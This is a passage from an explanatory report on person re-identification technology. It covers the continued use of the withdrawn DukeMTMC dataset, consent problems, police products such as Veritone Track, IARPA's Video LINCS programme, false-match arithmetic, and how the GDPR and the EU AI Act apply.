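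In June, after the student newspaper covered the story, Tomasi apologised to the university and to everyone he had recorded. He wrote that he had thought he was following the board's guidance, but had departed from it by recording outdoors and releasing the data without protections. He did not blame the board, because he had failed to consult it at critical points.

Tomasi also said that he had never worked on face recognition, and that his group studied the motion of objects in video, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other", and had no interest in who the people were. Tracking requires neither names nor faces, but the makers of a dataset do not decide what others do with it once it is public. Peng and colleagues note that the 2016 paper itself mentioned security and surveillance as applications, and Harvey found that people from the Duke footage later appeared in QMUL-SurvFace, a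 face recognition dataset.

Former students asked the newspaper how to find out whether they were in the data. Reporters could not obtain a list of names, and there may never have been one. A former student who has a photograph of herself from that day could probably use a re-ID model to find herself in the images, but that would not remove her from the copies other people hold.

### Use after the withdrawal

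Peng and colleagues studied how much difference the withdrawal made. They collected 1,393 papers that cited DukeMTMC or a dataset derived from it, then read a sample of 275, about a fifth. Of the 73 uses of the data they found in sampled papers from 2020, 63 were of DukeMTMC-reID, nine were of other derived datasets, and only one was of the original video. Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 uses that year, although a paper that used two versions would count twice.

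Some of the 2020 papers may describe work that began before the withdrawal. But the researchers missed papers that used derived datasets they did not know about, and they did not look at use outside published research. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, which reported their earlier count, found at least 135 papers published after June 2019, of which at least 116 used derived datasets.

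Closing Duke's website had little effect because DukeMTMC-reID remained free to download elsewhere. The university's old page returned an error, and Tomasi's explanation appeared in a student newspaper that few re-ID researchers would read. One student asked on Reddit for a copy to use in a thesis on re-ID, apparently knowing only that the data had become unavailable. By contrast, the creators of Tiny Images, a general image collection, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies when they withdrew it over offensive labels and lack of consent.

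The licence did not prevent surveillance uses either. It forbids commercial use, but Peng and colleagues point out that government use is not commercial. They also found it unclear whether the restriction covers models trained on the images.

Mamedov and colleagues acknowledge in the DynaMix paper that DukeMTMC-reID was "withdrawn over ethical concerns", and say they include it because it is so common in evaluations of this kind. All four of their experiments with several labelled datasets use it, three for training and one for testing. DynaMix's best scores on Market-1501 and MSMT17, when the model had not been trained on the dataset being tested, therefore come from models trained partly on the Duke images.

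Iqbal, Tian and colleagues also train and test on the dataset in *AIDA-ReID* (May 2026). They describe their use as strictly for academic research and do not mention the withdrawal in that passage. Academic use complies with the licence, but the objection was to how the Duke team had collected and released the pictures, and that objection applies to any use of them.

### Consent in the other datasets

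Less is clear about Market-1501 and MSMT17, which also show people on university campuses. Mamedov and colleagues describe both datasets' cameras, images, people and labels, but do not discuss whether the people knew about the filming or agreed to it. Neither the Duke case nor the absence of a similar scandal shows whether anyone asked them. The answer matters because most of the transfer results described so far depend on at least one of these datasets.

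DynaMix was also trained on LUPerson and LUPerson-NL, two collections of images of people taken from YouTube videos. Tracking software can label such images without anyone knowing who the people are or contacting them. The uploader chose to publish the video, but a passer-by in the background may not know it exists, let alone that a re-ID model was trained on it. It is unclear what was done about consent for either collection.

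Much of the data behind the best transfer results so far is online video, for which individual consent would be hardest to obtain. Researchers can get consent for staged recordings, even large ones. The BRIAR programme's training data shows more people than DukeMTMC does, and they agreed to take part. But BRIAR had the budget of an intelligence research agency, and planned recordings of volunteers vary much less than thousands of videos from different places.

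### The arguments for using the Duke images

When asked whether the filming was legal, Schoenfeld said that outdoor areas of the campus are public spaces, where anyone can appear in an Instagram post or on a security camera. Filming in public is also scientifically useful, because a system meant for crowded stations needs to be tested on crowds, and volunteers who know what a study is about may walk and dress differently from people going about their day.

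Appearing in DukeMTMC is very different from appearing in the background of a photograph. The Duke team followed each person across eight cameras, linked the sightings under one number and gave the result to anyone who wanted it. In 2020, ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, said it was unlikely that all the students knew about the recording. They added that students have little power compared with the university filming them, which makes it harder to object.

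The public-space argument is especially weak in the Duke case because the review board had set stricter terms than the law does, and the researchers broke those terms. It would be stronger for a dataset whose makers had approval to film outdoors and publish the results.

One reason researchers give for still using DukeMTMC-reID is that it lets them compare new methods with earlier ones. A score means little by itself, and researchers have published scores on this dataset for many earlier methods. A team that leaves it out loses those comparisons or has to rerun the older methods on other data.

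The NeurIPS reviewers rejected this kind of argument, writing that uncritical use by others "does not make it appropriate". The conference's ethics panel recommended that no accepted paper use DukeMTMC. The conference then accepted a re-ID paper on condition that its authors remove every result on the dataset, explain that it should no longer be used, and reproduce their findings on other datasets. They did so, and the conference published the paper, which shows that at least one team could support its claims without the Duke images.

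Comparability is also of limited value in practice, because published scores for the same method can differ a lot between papers. Some researchers already train on CUHK-SYSU instead of DukeMTMC-reID. Each new paper that includes the Duke images for comparison gives the next team the same reason to include them.

Crawford and Paglen, critics of machine learning datasets quoted by Peng and colleagues, offer a better argument for keeping some access. If systems in everyday use were trained on a withdrawn dataset, researchers may need to examine it to understand how those systems behave. That could justify giving auditors controlled access, but it doesn't require using the dataset as a routine benchmark.

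### From research papers to surveillance patents

Companies and military academies were using the Duke data, but one dataset is little evidence of how often computer vision research leads to surveillance. For *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

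According to the publisher's release in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, five times as many papers contributed to surveillance-related patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s. The United States and China produced by far the most such papers. In a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers read and labelled this sample by hand.

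The sample is small but large enough to support the main point. The usual approximate 95% margin for a share p in a random sample of n is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives about 84% to 96% for the papers and 79% to 93% for the patents. These ranges account only for sampling error. Readers could still disagree about what counts as data about people, and the result may not hold for research that no patent cites, because the sampled patents cited the sampled papers.

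The category is also much broader than surveillance. It includes body parts, everyday activities such as shopping, and spaces such as homes, streets and offices. A driverless car that brakes for pedestrians also extracts data about people. A patent that cites a paper may be based on little of the paper's work, and many patents never become products.

The fivefold increase is harder to interpret. It is a count of papers, and the conference grew a great deal over those decades, so the figure alone does not show that a larger share of the research led to surveillance. The study may also miss some of the most relevant work. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that published papers exclude classified projects and unpublished research by companies.

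Kalluri and colleagues also found that papers often refer to people as "objects", which can hide the surveillance potential of the research. Tomasi also used the word when he described his work on the motion of people, cars and fish, though it may be a fair term for methods that can track anything. But a 2017 follow-up by the Duke dataset's creators, which Harvey cites, mentions analysing crowds and social gatherings for surveillance and security. The purpose of re-ID is less ambiguous than that of most computer vision research, since it is usually to find a particular person on other cameras.

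### Tevian and Moscow's face recognition system

Governments fund re-ID research in several countries. China's national science foundation supported *AIDA-ReID*, and Russia's Ministry of Economic Development supported DynaMix. Such funding doesn't show that a project was meant for surveillance, since both bodies support many kinds of work. The DynaMix paper lists Lomonosov Moscow State University and Tevian, a Moscow company, as its affiliations.

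In July 2023, *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023) added Tevian to the EU's sanctions list for serious human rights violations. The entry describes Tevian as a face recognition company that worked with Moscow's Department of Information Technologies to develop the city's face recognition system, whose data goes to the police.

According to the Council, the police used the system to monitor and arbitrarily detain independent journalists and opposition activists. These people had protested peacefully in support of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny and against government corruption and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The police also used the system to track down draftees trying to avoid being sent to the war. The Council concluded that Tevian was responsible for "technical or material support for serious human rights violations". The same day, it also listed the Moscow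 police, the city's technology department, the face recognition company NtechLab, and Elektronnaya Moskva, a city-founded company that had organised tenders for the software.

A company under EU sanctions for its part in a police surveillance system is listed as an affiliation on the paper with some of the best published results for re-ID on unfamiliar cameras. Some versions of that paper's model were trained on images of people whom Duke researchers filmed walking to class in 2014.

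The listing concerns only face recognition. It does not mention re-ID, DynaMix or any of the paper's three authors, so it is not evidence that they worked on the Moscow system or that the city's police have used their model. It also records the Council's reasons for imposing sanctions, not a court verdict.

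## Who uses re-identification, and what harm can it do?

Police and security staff already use software that follows people across cameras without recognising their faces. Much of the public information about these products comes from the companies that sell them, which describe what a user can do but say little about their models. It is often unclear whether a product uses re-ID embeddings, attributes such as "red jacket", or both.

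### Veritone Track

One of the best-known examples is Track, a video search tool from the American company Veritone. Veritone says the user selects a person in one video, and Track finds similar-looking people in other videos and builds a timeline. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025), Track follows people by attributes such as body size, gender, hair colour and style, clothing and accessories. Agencies can add footage from body cameras, drones and public YouTube videos, as well as doorbell and phone footage that people share when police request it.

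Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, says in StateScoop's *New vehicle and people tracking software doesn't need biometrics or license plates* (2024) that Track grew out of police wanting a way to follow suspects after riots and high-profile thefts from shops. In October 2024, Track was "in trials" with customers that included police agencies and law firms representing police. By May 2025 it had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities. Federal prosecutors had been using it in criminal investigations since August 2024. The number of customers doesn't measure how often they search or what they find.

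Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, told MIT Technology Review that Track was meant to help find criminals where the law does not let police track faces. It also works when a face is hidden or out of view.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which learned of Track from the magazine, said Track was the first nonbiometric tracking system it had seen used at scale in the United States. Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, called it "a potentially authoritarian technology" that would help police solve some crimes but also make abuse easier. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU attorney, said police might now search videos that had not interested them before, because Track does not need a clear view of a face.

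Gacek replied that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of videos faster, not a general surveillance tool. In October 2024, however, Veritone had suggested in its marketing that Track could be used for "near real-time surveillance during public gatherings or protests", in a passage mainly about suspicious vehicles. "Near real-time" may have meant fast processing of recordings, since Track still ran only on recorded video in May 2025. Steelberg said then that a live version was less than a year away.

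That version may not have been released. Intel's *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows* (2026), a July product sheet, still describes Track as a tool for recorded video. Veritone has meanwhile won more government business. In June 2025, it announced a contract of up to five years with the US Air Force's investigators for the suite of evidence software that includes Track, but it didn't say whether they will use Track itself. In September 2026, Veritone became one of 12 approved suppliers of digital forensic software to British police. It didn't mention Track in that announcement either, and it warned investors that police forces may not buy anything through the arrangement.

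### Attributes or embeddings?

An attribute search returns everyone who fits a description, whereas an embedding search can also use details that aren't among the listed attributes, such as the way a coat hangs. Accuracy figures from re-ID benchmarks apply only to embedding searches.

Track could use either embeddings or attribute search. Veritone refers to "confidence-based similarity detection", and the user starts from a person in a video, both of which suggest embeddings. But Gacek told StateScoop that the software relies on attributes such as height and distinguishing clothing or marks, which sounds more like an attribute search. A product can also combine the two, for example by filtering for men in dark coats and then ranking those who remain.

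Descriptions of Track's output conflict as well. Veritone advertises it as "uniquely identifying" people without personally identifiable information, while Intel states that it does not perform "automated identification". The two companies may mean different things, since software can single a person out without knowing their name. That anonymity ends as soon as someone attaches a name to any one sighting. Veritone's website also calls the people in the footage "human-like objects", wording similar to what Kalluri and colleagues criticised in research papers.

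### Appearance search in other products

Some camera systems have a similar search built in. Avigilon Appearance Search, from Motorola Solutions, lets an operator search several sites for someone by clothing colour, gender and age category, and can show the person's route or last known location. It also uses facial features, so it can find the same person after a change of clothes. Buyers therefore can't assume that a product called "appearance search" ignores faces.

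Another product, airaTrack, seems closer to re-ID as researchers define it. According to promotional material published by Intel, an investigation starts from an event on one camera, and the software compares people across other cameras to reconstruct the target's movements. It does not need a list of known people. It is marketed for stadiums and company campuses. The vendor's claim that it replaces hours of manual review is not a measured result.

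Some investigators in France's Interior Ministry have used software such as BriefCam to search recorded video since 2015, according to the country's data protection authority, CNIL (2024). The software can find a vehicle or a person matching a description without recognising faces. BriefCam's European sales director said its tools run in police stations in more than 100 French municipalities, according to Biometric Update's *French police may have been unlawfully using facial recognition since 2015*. He added that the company had "very little information on how our tool is used".

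Police forces that have the software do not necessarily use it much. Vie publique's *Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo par les services de la police*, an official report on the police and gendarmerie, describes a low rate of use.

BriefCam's method is also uncertain. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French campaign group, challenged the software's use in the town of Moirans. The group's court filing describes a function called "appearance similarity". The name suggests embeddings, but the filing explains it as a search using filters. A passage quoted in the filing lists typical filters, including bag type, sleeve length and clothing colour. The filing comes from one side of a lawsuit, so it is better evidence of the group's objections than of how the software works.

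### Video LINCS

The US intelligence research agency IARPA is funding a more ambitious programme, Video LINCS, which aims to follow everyone in a collection of videos without an operator having to choose a person. *Video Linking and Intelligence from Non-Collaborative Sensors (Video LINCS)* (Meth, 2024), a presentation to prospective contractors, describes software that would find every person in the raw footage, link each one's appearances across all cameras, and plot their tracks on a map with times and coordinates. Analysts could then look for unusual patterns of movement.

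The cameras may be on buildings, on drones or in people's hands, and the developers get no images from them in advance. Meth also told contractors to expect few usable faces. Video LINCS is therefore an attempt to make re-identification work on unseen camera networks, with body and clothing as the main evidence.

Meth set these targets, along with provisional sizes for the tests:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
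|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1), people in the same clothes | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy (F1), people whose appearance has changed | – | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Speed compared with linking by hand | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| People to follow in the test | 750 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Other people who may cause confusion | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

F1 here is calculated from individual appearances in the video:

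F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of appearances the system links to the right person, FP the number of wrong links and FN the number of appearances it misses. If people appear 100 times and the system links 90 to the right person, misses 10 and makes 10 wrong links, F1 is 180/200, or 0.9. Meth took the measure from the 2016 paper that introduced DukeMTMC.

The programme is due to last four years. IARPA's *Video Linking and Intelligence from Non-Collaborative Sensors* names four main contractors, including SRI International and Systems and Technology Research. In IARPA's *LINCing People, Vehicles, and Objects in Time and Place* (2024), Meth said that the capability did not yet exist, but that he was confident the agency would pass it to US intelligence agencies once it was finished.

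The results that Tu, Narayan and colleagues report in *TransFIRA+* (November 2026) give some idea of progress. Their method predicts which video frames a recognition model can use and gives those frames more weight. They tested it on two private Video LINCS datasets of actors who had signed consent forms. With 26 people and six cameras, indoors and in a courtyard, the right person came first for 79.7% of queries, and mAP was 63.0%. With 66 people and 11 cameras covering places such as roads, car parks and stairwells, those figures were 60.8% and 26.4%. The part of the system that rates frames had not been trained on images from these cameras.

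Faces were typically 33 pixels high in the first dataset and 16 in the second, and adding them to the body match raised mAP by less than half a point. The test was easier than the programme's final task because human annotators had already marked each person's track within each camera. The scores are also not F1 values, so they do not show whether the contractors are meeting Meth's targets.

### The case for use

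Organisations record far more video than anyone can watch. Gacek told StateScoop about a university police chief who had access to 3,000 cameras and no practical way of monitoring them. Meth cites BriefCam's figure of 59,000 hours of video in the investigation of a single shooting. One person watching for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need nearly 30 years to watch it all. At 1,000 times that speed, it would take a little over a week.

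Re-ID may be best suited to searching for a missing child. The child is probably still wearing the same clothes and can't have gone far, so staff need to search only a few hours of video from nearby cameras. Mistakes also do little harm, since staff can glance at 100 wrong pictures and move on. Veritone advertises Track for finding missing people in the first 48 hours. But the large re-ID benchmarks come from university campuses, which probably have few children, so their scores may not apply.

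The second argument is that re-ID can follow suspects whose faces are covered. It could, for example, link a masked shoplifter to footage from before they put the mask on. Gacek says that in riot cases, investigators generally know who they are looking for and use Track to find more footage of them. That lowers the risk of naming the wrong person at the start, but an investigator who expects to see a particular person may accept a weak match.

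Steelberg also hopes that Track will exonerate people as often as it helps to catch them. A sighting across town at the time of a crime could clear a suspect. But re-ID misses many true matches, so failing to find someone is poor evidence that they were elsewhere, and a false match could give a guilty person an alibi. The benefit to innocent people also depends on whether defence lawyers can see the results or run their own searches.

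Most of the evidence for these benefits is about what the software can do. For example, in the live test by Huaman and colleagues, a re-ID system found people in real street footage reasonably well, but the test did not measure whether the system improved the outcomes of cases. Veritone says its technology is "drastically improving case clearance rates", but gives no figures. StateScoop notes that, by many estimates, police solve under 10% of property crimes, which shows that they need help but not that Track provides it. A useful study would compare how quickly police find missing people, or how often they charge the right suspect, in similar cases with and without the software.

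### One query and 100,000 passers-by

A false match occurs when the system matches a stranger to the person in the query. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons with strangers that produce a false match, and it depends on the similarity threshold the operator sets.

Suppose police search a day's video from a busy station, in which 100,000 people appear, for one suspect. With a false-match rate of 0.1%, they should expect

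100,000 × 0.001 = 100

false matches. There is at most one right answer, and the system may miss it. If the suspect is in the footage with probability p, the system recognises them with probability t, and it compares the query with N strangers at a false-match rate f, then the share of matches that are correct is on average about

pt / (pt + Nf)

Realistic values for t come from Tu and colleagues, who tested body matching on footage from IARPA's BRIAR programme. The table uses results from one version of their method and assumes the suspect passed through the station, so p is 1.

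| False-match rate | Expected false matches | Chance of finding the suspect | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 64.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 36.9% | 3.6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1 | 10.4% | 51% |

At the loosest threshold, the system finds the suspect about two times in three, but only about one match in 156 is right. At the strictest, half the matches are right, but the system finds the suspect only one time in ten. Face matching does far better on the same benchmark. Tu and colleagues recognised 89% of people at the strictest of these rates, using a model trained on BRIAR images.

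A lower value of p is often more realistic. At the Cleveland airport, one in seven people appeared on a second camera. If p is one in seven, only about one match in 1,100 is correct at a false-match rate of 0.1%.

These figures come from one benchmark and could be better or worse elsewhere. A search for someone in the same clothes an hour later should succeed more often than a search in BRIAR's long-range footage. But a threshold that gives a false match rate of 0.1% on test footage may give 0.5% on a new camera network, which would mean 500 false matches. The rate also varies from person to person, since a suspect in a plain black coat may resemble hundreds of people on a winter morning and one in an orange coat almost nobody.

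Police can reduce the number of false matches by using other information. If they know that the suspect left a shop at 5.10 pm and could have reached the station only between 5.20 and 5.30, perhaps 2,000 people remain and the expected number of false matches falls to two. A human reviewer can also reject many candidates at a glance. However, the false matches that remain after both steps are the people who look most like the suspect and were nearby at the right time, so they are the most likely to convince an officer and a court.

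### From a false match to a wrongful stop

A false match harms someone when police act on it by stopping them, searching their home or arresting them. Wrongful arrests by officers who trusted face recognition too much prompted some of the laws that now restrict it, according to MIT Technology Review.

Neither that article nor The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*, which discussed Track a month later, describes a wrongful stop caused by Track. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Steelberg said that several ongoing cases included video evidence from Track, but would not name them. Someone police stop because of a match may never learn that software was involved, especially if they are released after a few minutes.

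Police can also use a system for a long time before the public finds out. According to The Marshall Project, officers in New Orleans received live face recognition alerts from a private camera network for two years, and made dozens of arrests, before The Washington Post reported on it. Even when someone sues, it can be hard to establish whether police used the software. Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* reports that a woman sued the Detroit police, saying they wrongfully arrested her based on a face recognition match. The police say they did not use face recognition in her case.

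Re-ID could cause a further kind of error because it produces timelines as well as single matches. After one wrong link, a timeline may contain sightings in several places that look like independent confirmation but all depend on the same mistake.

### Unequal errors

According to MIT Technology Review, numerous studies have found face recognition less accurate for nonwhite people, but those findings do not necessarily apply to software that matches people by their bodies and clothes. On the modest-attire benchmark, re-ID was much less accurate for women than for men. The benchmark measured how well the model ranked the right person, so it does not show how often the model matched the wrong one.

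An acceptable average false-match rate can hide unequal rates between groups. In an invented example, 80,000 of the 100,000 people at the station belong to a group with a false-match rate of 0.05%, and the other 20,000 belong to a group with a rate of 0.3%. The average is 0.1%.

| Group | People | False-match rate | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80,000 | 0.05% | 40 |
| Minority | 20,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
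| Everyone | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The overall rate is still 0.1%, but a fifth of the crowd receives 60% of the false matches. A minority could have a higher rate because the training data included few similar people, or because many of its members wear clothes that the model can't tell apart. Who is falsely matched also depends on whom police search for. If most queries show young men in hooded tops, most false matches will be other young men in hooded tops.

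A Veritone spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that skin tone is one of the attributes Track's algorithm uses to tell people apart. Users can't select it as a search term, so the Marshall Project's report that the algorithm can't be used to track people by skin colour is only partly true. A query showing a dark-skinned suspect may still bring up other dark-skinned people, even though the operator never asked for them. To find out how often this leads to false matches, a tester would need to run searches for people of different skin tones and report the rate for each group.

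### When the search is right

Correct matches can also do harm. Cameras have long recorded people in public, but most footage was hard to use unless an operator knew where and when to look. Re-ID lets the operator search it by person. Starting from a picture of someone at a shop in July, an operator can find the same person at a clinic in June and a political meeting in May, if the video has been kept and the model can match the person despite changes in appearance.

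Changes of clothing make this harder over long periods, but Wessler gives the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter. He considers tracking such a person across many saved videos "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

Timelines also reveal who people meet. Veritone advertises that Track helps investigators understand a person's "activities and associations", and Intel says its timelines reveal "movements, interactions, and contextual relationships". Someone who talks to a suspect at a bus stop may become part of an investigation. A system like Video LINCS would make this easier, because it would have linked the sightings of each person before an analyst asked about anyone.

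The two sides disagree about whether this is a new power or a faster version of an old one. Gacek's "culling tool" saves officers from watching hours of video, which they were always entitled to do. Wessler argues that Track creates "a capability that no cop ever had before". The time saved supports Wessler's view. If following one person through a city's cameras takes a team of officers several weeks, they will do it only for serious crimes. If it takes a few minutes, they can do it for minor ones, or out of curiosity.

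Police already search stored footage from other camera systems for minor matters. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports on 1,200 logs in which police gave loitering as a reason for pulling footage of people in cars and on foot. The cameras come from Flock Safety, a company best known for licence plate readers. The report does not show that the searches used re-ID.

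### Protests

Protesters are especially exposed because organisers announce the time and place, and many cameras record the crowd. An officer with a picture of a marcher could trace the person back through earlier footage to a station or home, where a payment, a number plate or an address may reveal their name. A mask offers little protection because the software works from the body and clothes, so it can help police find a masked protester as easily as a masked thief.

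Stanley thought abuse was particularly likely in US federal agencies in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security had announced that it would monitor immigrants' social media and use what it found to deny visas and green cards. Immigration officers had also detained activists after they made pro-Palestinian statements or appeared at protests. The department uses other Veritone software, including face recognition, but Veritone would not say which parts of the department or of other federal agencies use Track.

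The EU says police in Moscow used face recognition to detain peaceful protesters, which shows that governments do use camera networks in this way. The case does not show how many people stayed home as a result, because people who avoid a protest do not appear in its footage, and they may have other reasons, such as the weather or fear of violence. To estimate the effect, researchers could ask people about their plans before and after telling a random half of them that police will use re-ID on the footage, though stated plans may differ from what people do. They could also compare protest attendance in similar cities before and after only some of them install the technology.

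Someone who believes that police can trace every marcher may stay away from a protest even if the software fails on most of them, and vague or exaggerated marketing could add to that fear. People who have never heard of re-ID can't be deterred by it, but police can still search for them later.

### What better transfer changes

Track's users can combine video from body cameras, drones, phones and YouTube, which differ in angle, light and image quality. Nobody can collect training images from every camera in advance. Poor transfer has therefore limited this kind of search, and methods that work on unfamiliar cameras make it more effective.

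A more accurate model makes any single search less likely to flag an innocent passer-by. If the false-match rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% and the chance of finding the right person stays the same, a search of 100,000 people produces ten false matches instead of 100. But agencies might well search more often if the results become more useful, and an agency that went from 100 such searches a year to 1,000 would still produce 10,000 false matches a year.

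More accurate matching improves long timelines even more than single matches. If the reliability of each link rises from 90% to 98%, the reliability of a five-link timeline rises from 59% to 90%. This makes it easier to trust a lost child's route through a shopping centre, but also a record of where someone went after a demonstration. Lower error rates don't reduce the privacy risk of such a record, which depends on who may search the footage, for what reasons and how long the operator keeps it.

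## Does the law treat re-identification as biometric identification?

Who may run such searches depends partly on whether the law counts re-ID as biometric. European data protection law probably covers most re-ID, although matching by clothing arguably falls outside it. The EU's AI Act is harder to apply. Most American face recognition laws don't cover re-ID. The British government, which is preparing a new law, has described search by clothing as non-biometric.

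Suppose a woman in a long green coat walks into a department store with twenty cameras. The store's software computes an embedding for each cropped image of a person, links the images that seem to show her based on her coat and build, and saves her route under the label "visitor 418". It ignores her face, and nobody at the store knows her name. Now suppose instead that police track her the same way across twenty street cameras because they suspect her of theft.

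### Biometric data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data as personal data from "specific technical processing relating to the physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics" of a person, which "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police processing instead, uses the same definition and allows this processing only where strictly necessary.

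Whether Article 9 applies therefore depends on the kind of data, how the system processes it, and why. Ordinary video of the woman is not biometric data by itself, but computing an embedding from it is technical processing. Her build, unlike her coat, is a physical characteristic. The store's purpose is to establish that the person by the lifts is the one who came in at the door.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, takes a broad view of when a system's purpose is to identify someone. In its guidance on video surveillance, the Board treats it as unique identification when a shop wants to detect that someone has come back or moved to another area, so that its screens can keep showing that person tailored advertisements. The Board also regards a system that uses physical characteristics to spot and track returning visitors to a shopping mall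 as biometric identification. The operator does not need to know anyone's name, so visitor 418 fits the description closely.

By contrast, the Board thinks Article 9 does not cover a system that only sorts customers by age and gender to choose an advertisement, as long as it creates no templates for recognising individuals. A template is a stored set of features extracted from an image, such as an embedding. On this view, Article 9 does not cover software that counts green coats, but it probably covers software that follows one woman in a green coat.

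A lawyer for the store could reply that the software recognises a coat, which is not a characteristic of a natural person. Most of the Board's examples involve faces, which people can't take off. The lawyer could also argue that the match is not unique. A single search of a busy station can return dozens of strangers, which falls far short of confirming who someone is. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked the Board to reassess when a system uniquely identifies people in its position paper *EDPB Guidelines on processing of personal data through video devices* (2019). The Board kept its example of the returning visitor in the final guidance of January 2020.

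The coat argument is stronger for a filter that looks only for "green coat" than for an embedding, which can also reveal a person's gender. Some models also find people after they change clothes, though much less often. A store that relied on this argument should have to show that its model fails when customers swap coats.

The argument about uniqueness would lead to a strange result, because the same software could become biometric when its accuracy improved or when the operator moved it from a crowded station to a quiet shop. Models that work better on unfamiliar cameras would be more likely to fall under Article 9. Face recognition also picks out lookalikes, yet the Board applies Article 9 to it without setting a maximum error rate.

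The Board says private operators will usually need explicit consent from everyone whose biometric data they process. In its example of a shop that uses face recognition for advertising, the system is unlawful if it creates templates of passers-by who have not agreed, even if it deletes them almost immediately. If visitor 418's embedding is biometric data, a department store probably could not follow her at all, because it can't get consent from everyone who walks in. If the embedding is not biometric data, the store could instead try to show that its legitimate interests outweigh her rights, which is a much easier test to meet.

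The rest of the GDPR applies on either reading. Its introductory text treats singling someone out as a way of identifying them, so visitor 418's route is personal data even without her name. The store must tell customers about the tracking, collect only the data it needs and delete them when it no longer needs them. It must also assess the risks beforehand if it systematically monitors a public area on a large scale.

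Re-ID even strengthens a customer's right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about her. The Board accepts that an operator may be unable to find someone in footage it can't search, but a store with re-ID can search its footage. A customer could send in a picture of herself and ask for her route, although the store would need to check that it was not giving her a stranger's.

No European regulator appears to have published a decision on whether a whole-body embedding is biometric data. Until a regulator or court decides, the Board's example is the best guide, and it supports the broader reading.

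### What counts as remote identification under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds rules for particular uses. It defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of human features to establish a person's identity by comparing their biometric data with stored biometric data. A remote biometric identification system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, using a "reference database".

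Under the Act, biometric identification does not have to involve a face. The introductory text lists body shape, gait and posture among the features a system might recognise. It doesn't list clothing, so the argument about the green coat arises here too.

It is also unclear whether the store has a reference database. In ordinary face recognition, police compare passers-by with a watchlist of people whose identities they already know. The store compares one unknown person with thousands of others. On a narrow reading, it has no reference database and establishes nobody's identity, but on a broad reading, its gallery of stored embeddings is the database, and recognising visitor 418 as the same individual is enough to establish identity.

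The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, offer some support for the broad reading. They define a database as any collection of data specially organised for rapid search and retrieval by a computer, and state that a face recognition database may be temporary. A re-ID gallery fits that definition. But the passage concerns a separate ban on collecting images of faces, and "database" may not mean the same thing in the rules on remote identification. The guidelines are also non-binding, as LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* points out, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

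The police version of the example may or may not count as biometric identification, depending on how the search starts. If officers start with a custody photograph of a named suspect and look for her on live cameras, the photograph works much like a watchlist with one entry. If they start with an unknown woman filmed outside a shop, they may not be establishing an identity yet. That could change when she pays by card and the police attach her name to the route. The law's wording allows the odd result that the same search needs a judge's permission in one case but not in the other.

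Where the Act does apply, it bans police from using remote biometric identification in real time in public spaces, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it beforehand. In an urgent case, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Ordinary shoplifting is not on the list of serious crimes, so if re-ID counts as remote biometric identification, police could not use it to follow the woman live for shoplifting.

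*EU AI Act unpacked 28*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that this ban covers only the use of a system, so a company may still develop and sell one. The ban also doesn't stop the store from following customers for its own purposes, or police from searching yesterday's recordings. But the Act counts a short delay as "real time", so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute before each search.

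The Act's ban on untargeted scraping of faces also has limited relevance to re-ID. It applies to AI tools that build face recognition databases from the internet or CCTV. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it does not cover other biometric data, such as voice samples, or face images used only to train a model when nobody is identified, so training sets of people cropped from YouTube videos would probably be exempt. However, under the same guidelines, a database counts if it *can* be used for face recognition. A re-ID gallery with sharp pictures of faces might meet that condition even if the software doesn't use the faces, though it's doubtful that cropping people from one's own cameras is "scraping".

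### Which EU duties apply now

The Act classifies remote biometric identification as a high-risk use, which brings further duties for suppliers and operators. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

| Rules | Start date | Effect on the example |
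|---|---|---|
| GDPR and Law Enforcement Directive | May 2018 | Apply to the store and the police; stricter if embeddings are biometric data |
| Ban on most real-time police use | 2 February 2025 | Applies to the police if re-ID is remote biometric identification |
| High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | Apply to supplier, store and police if re-ID is remote biometric identification |

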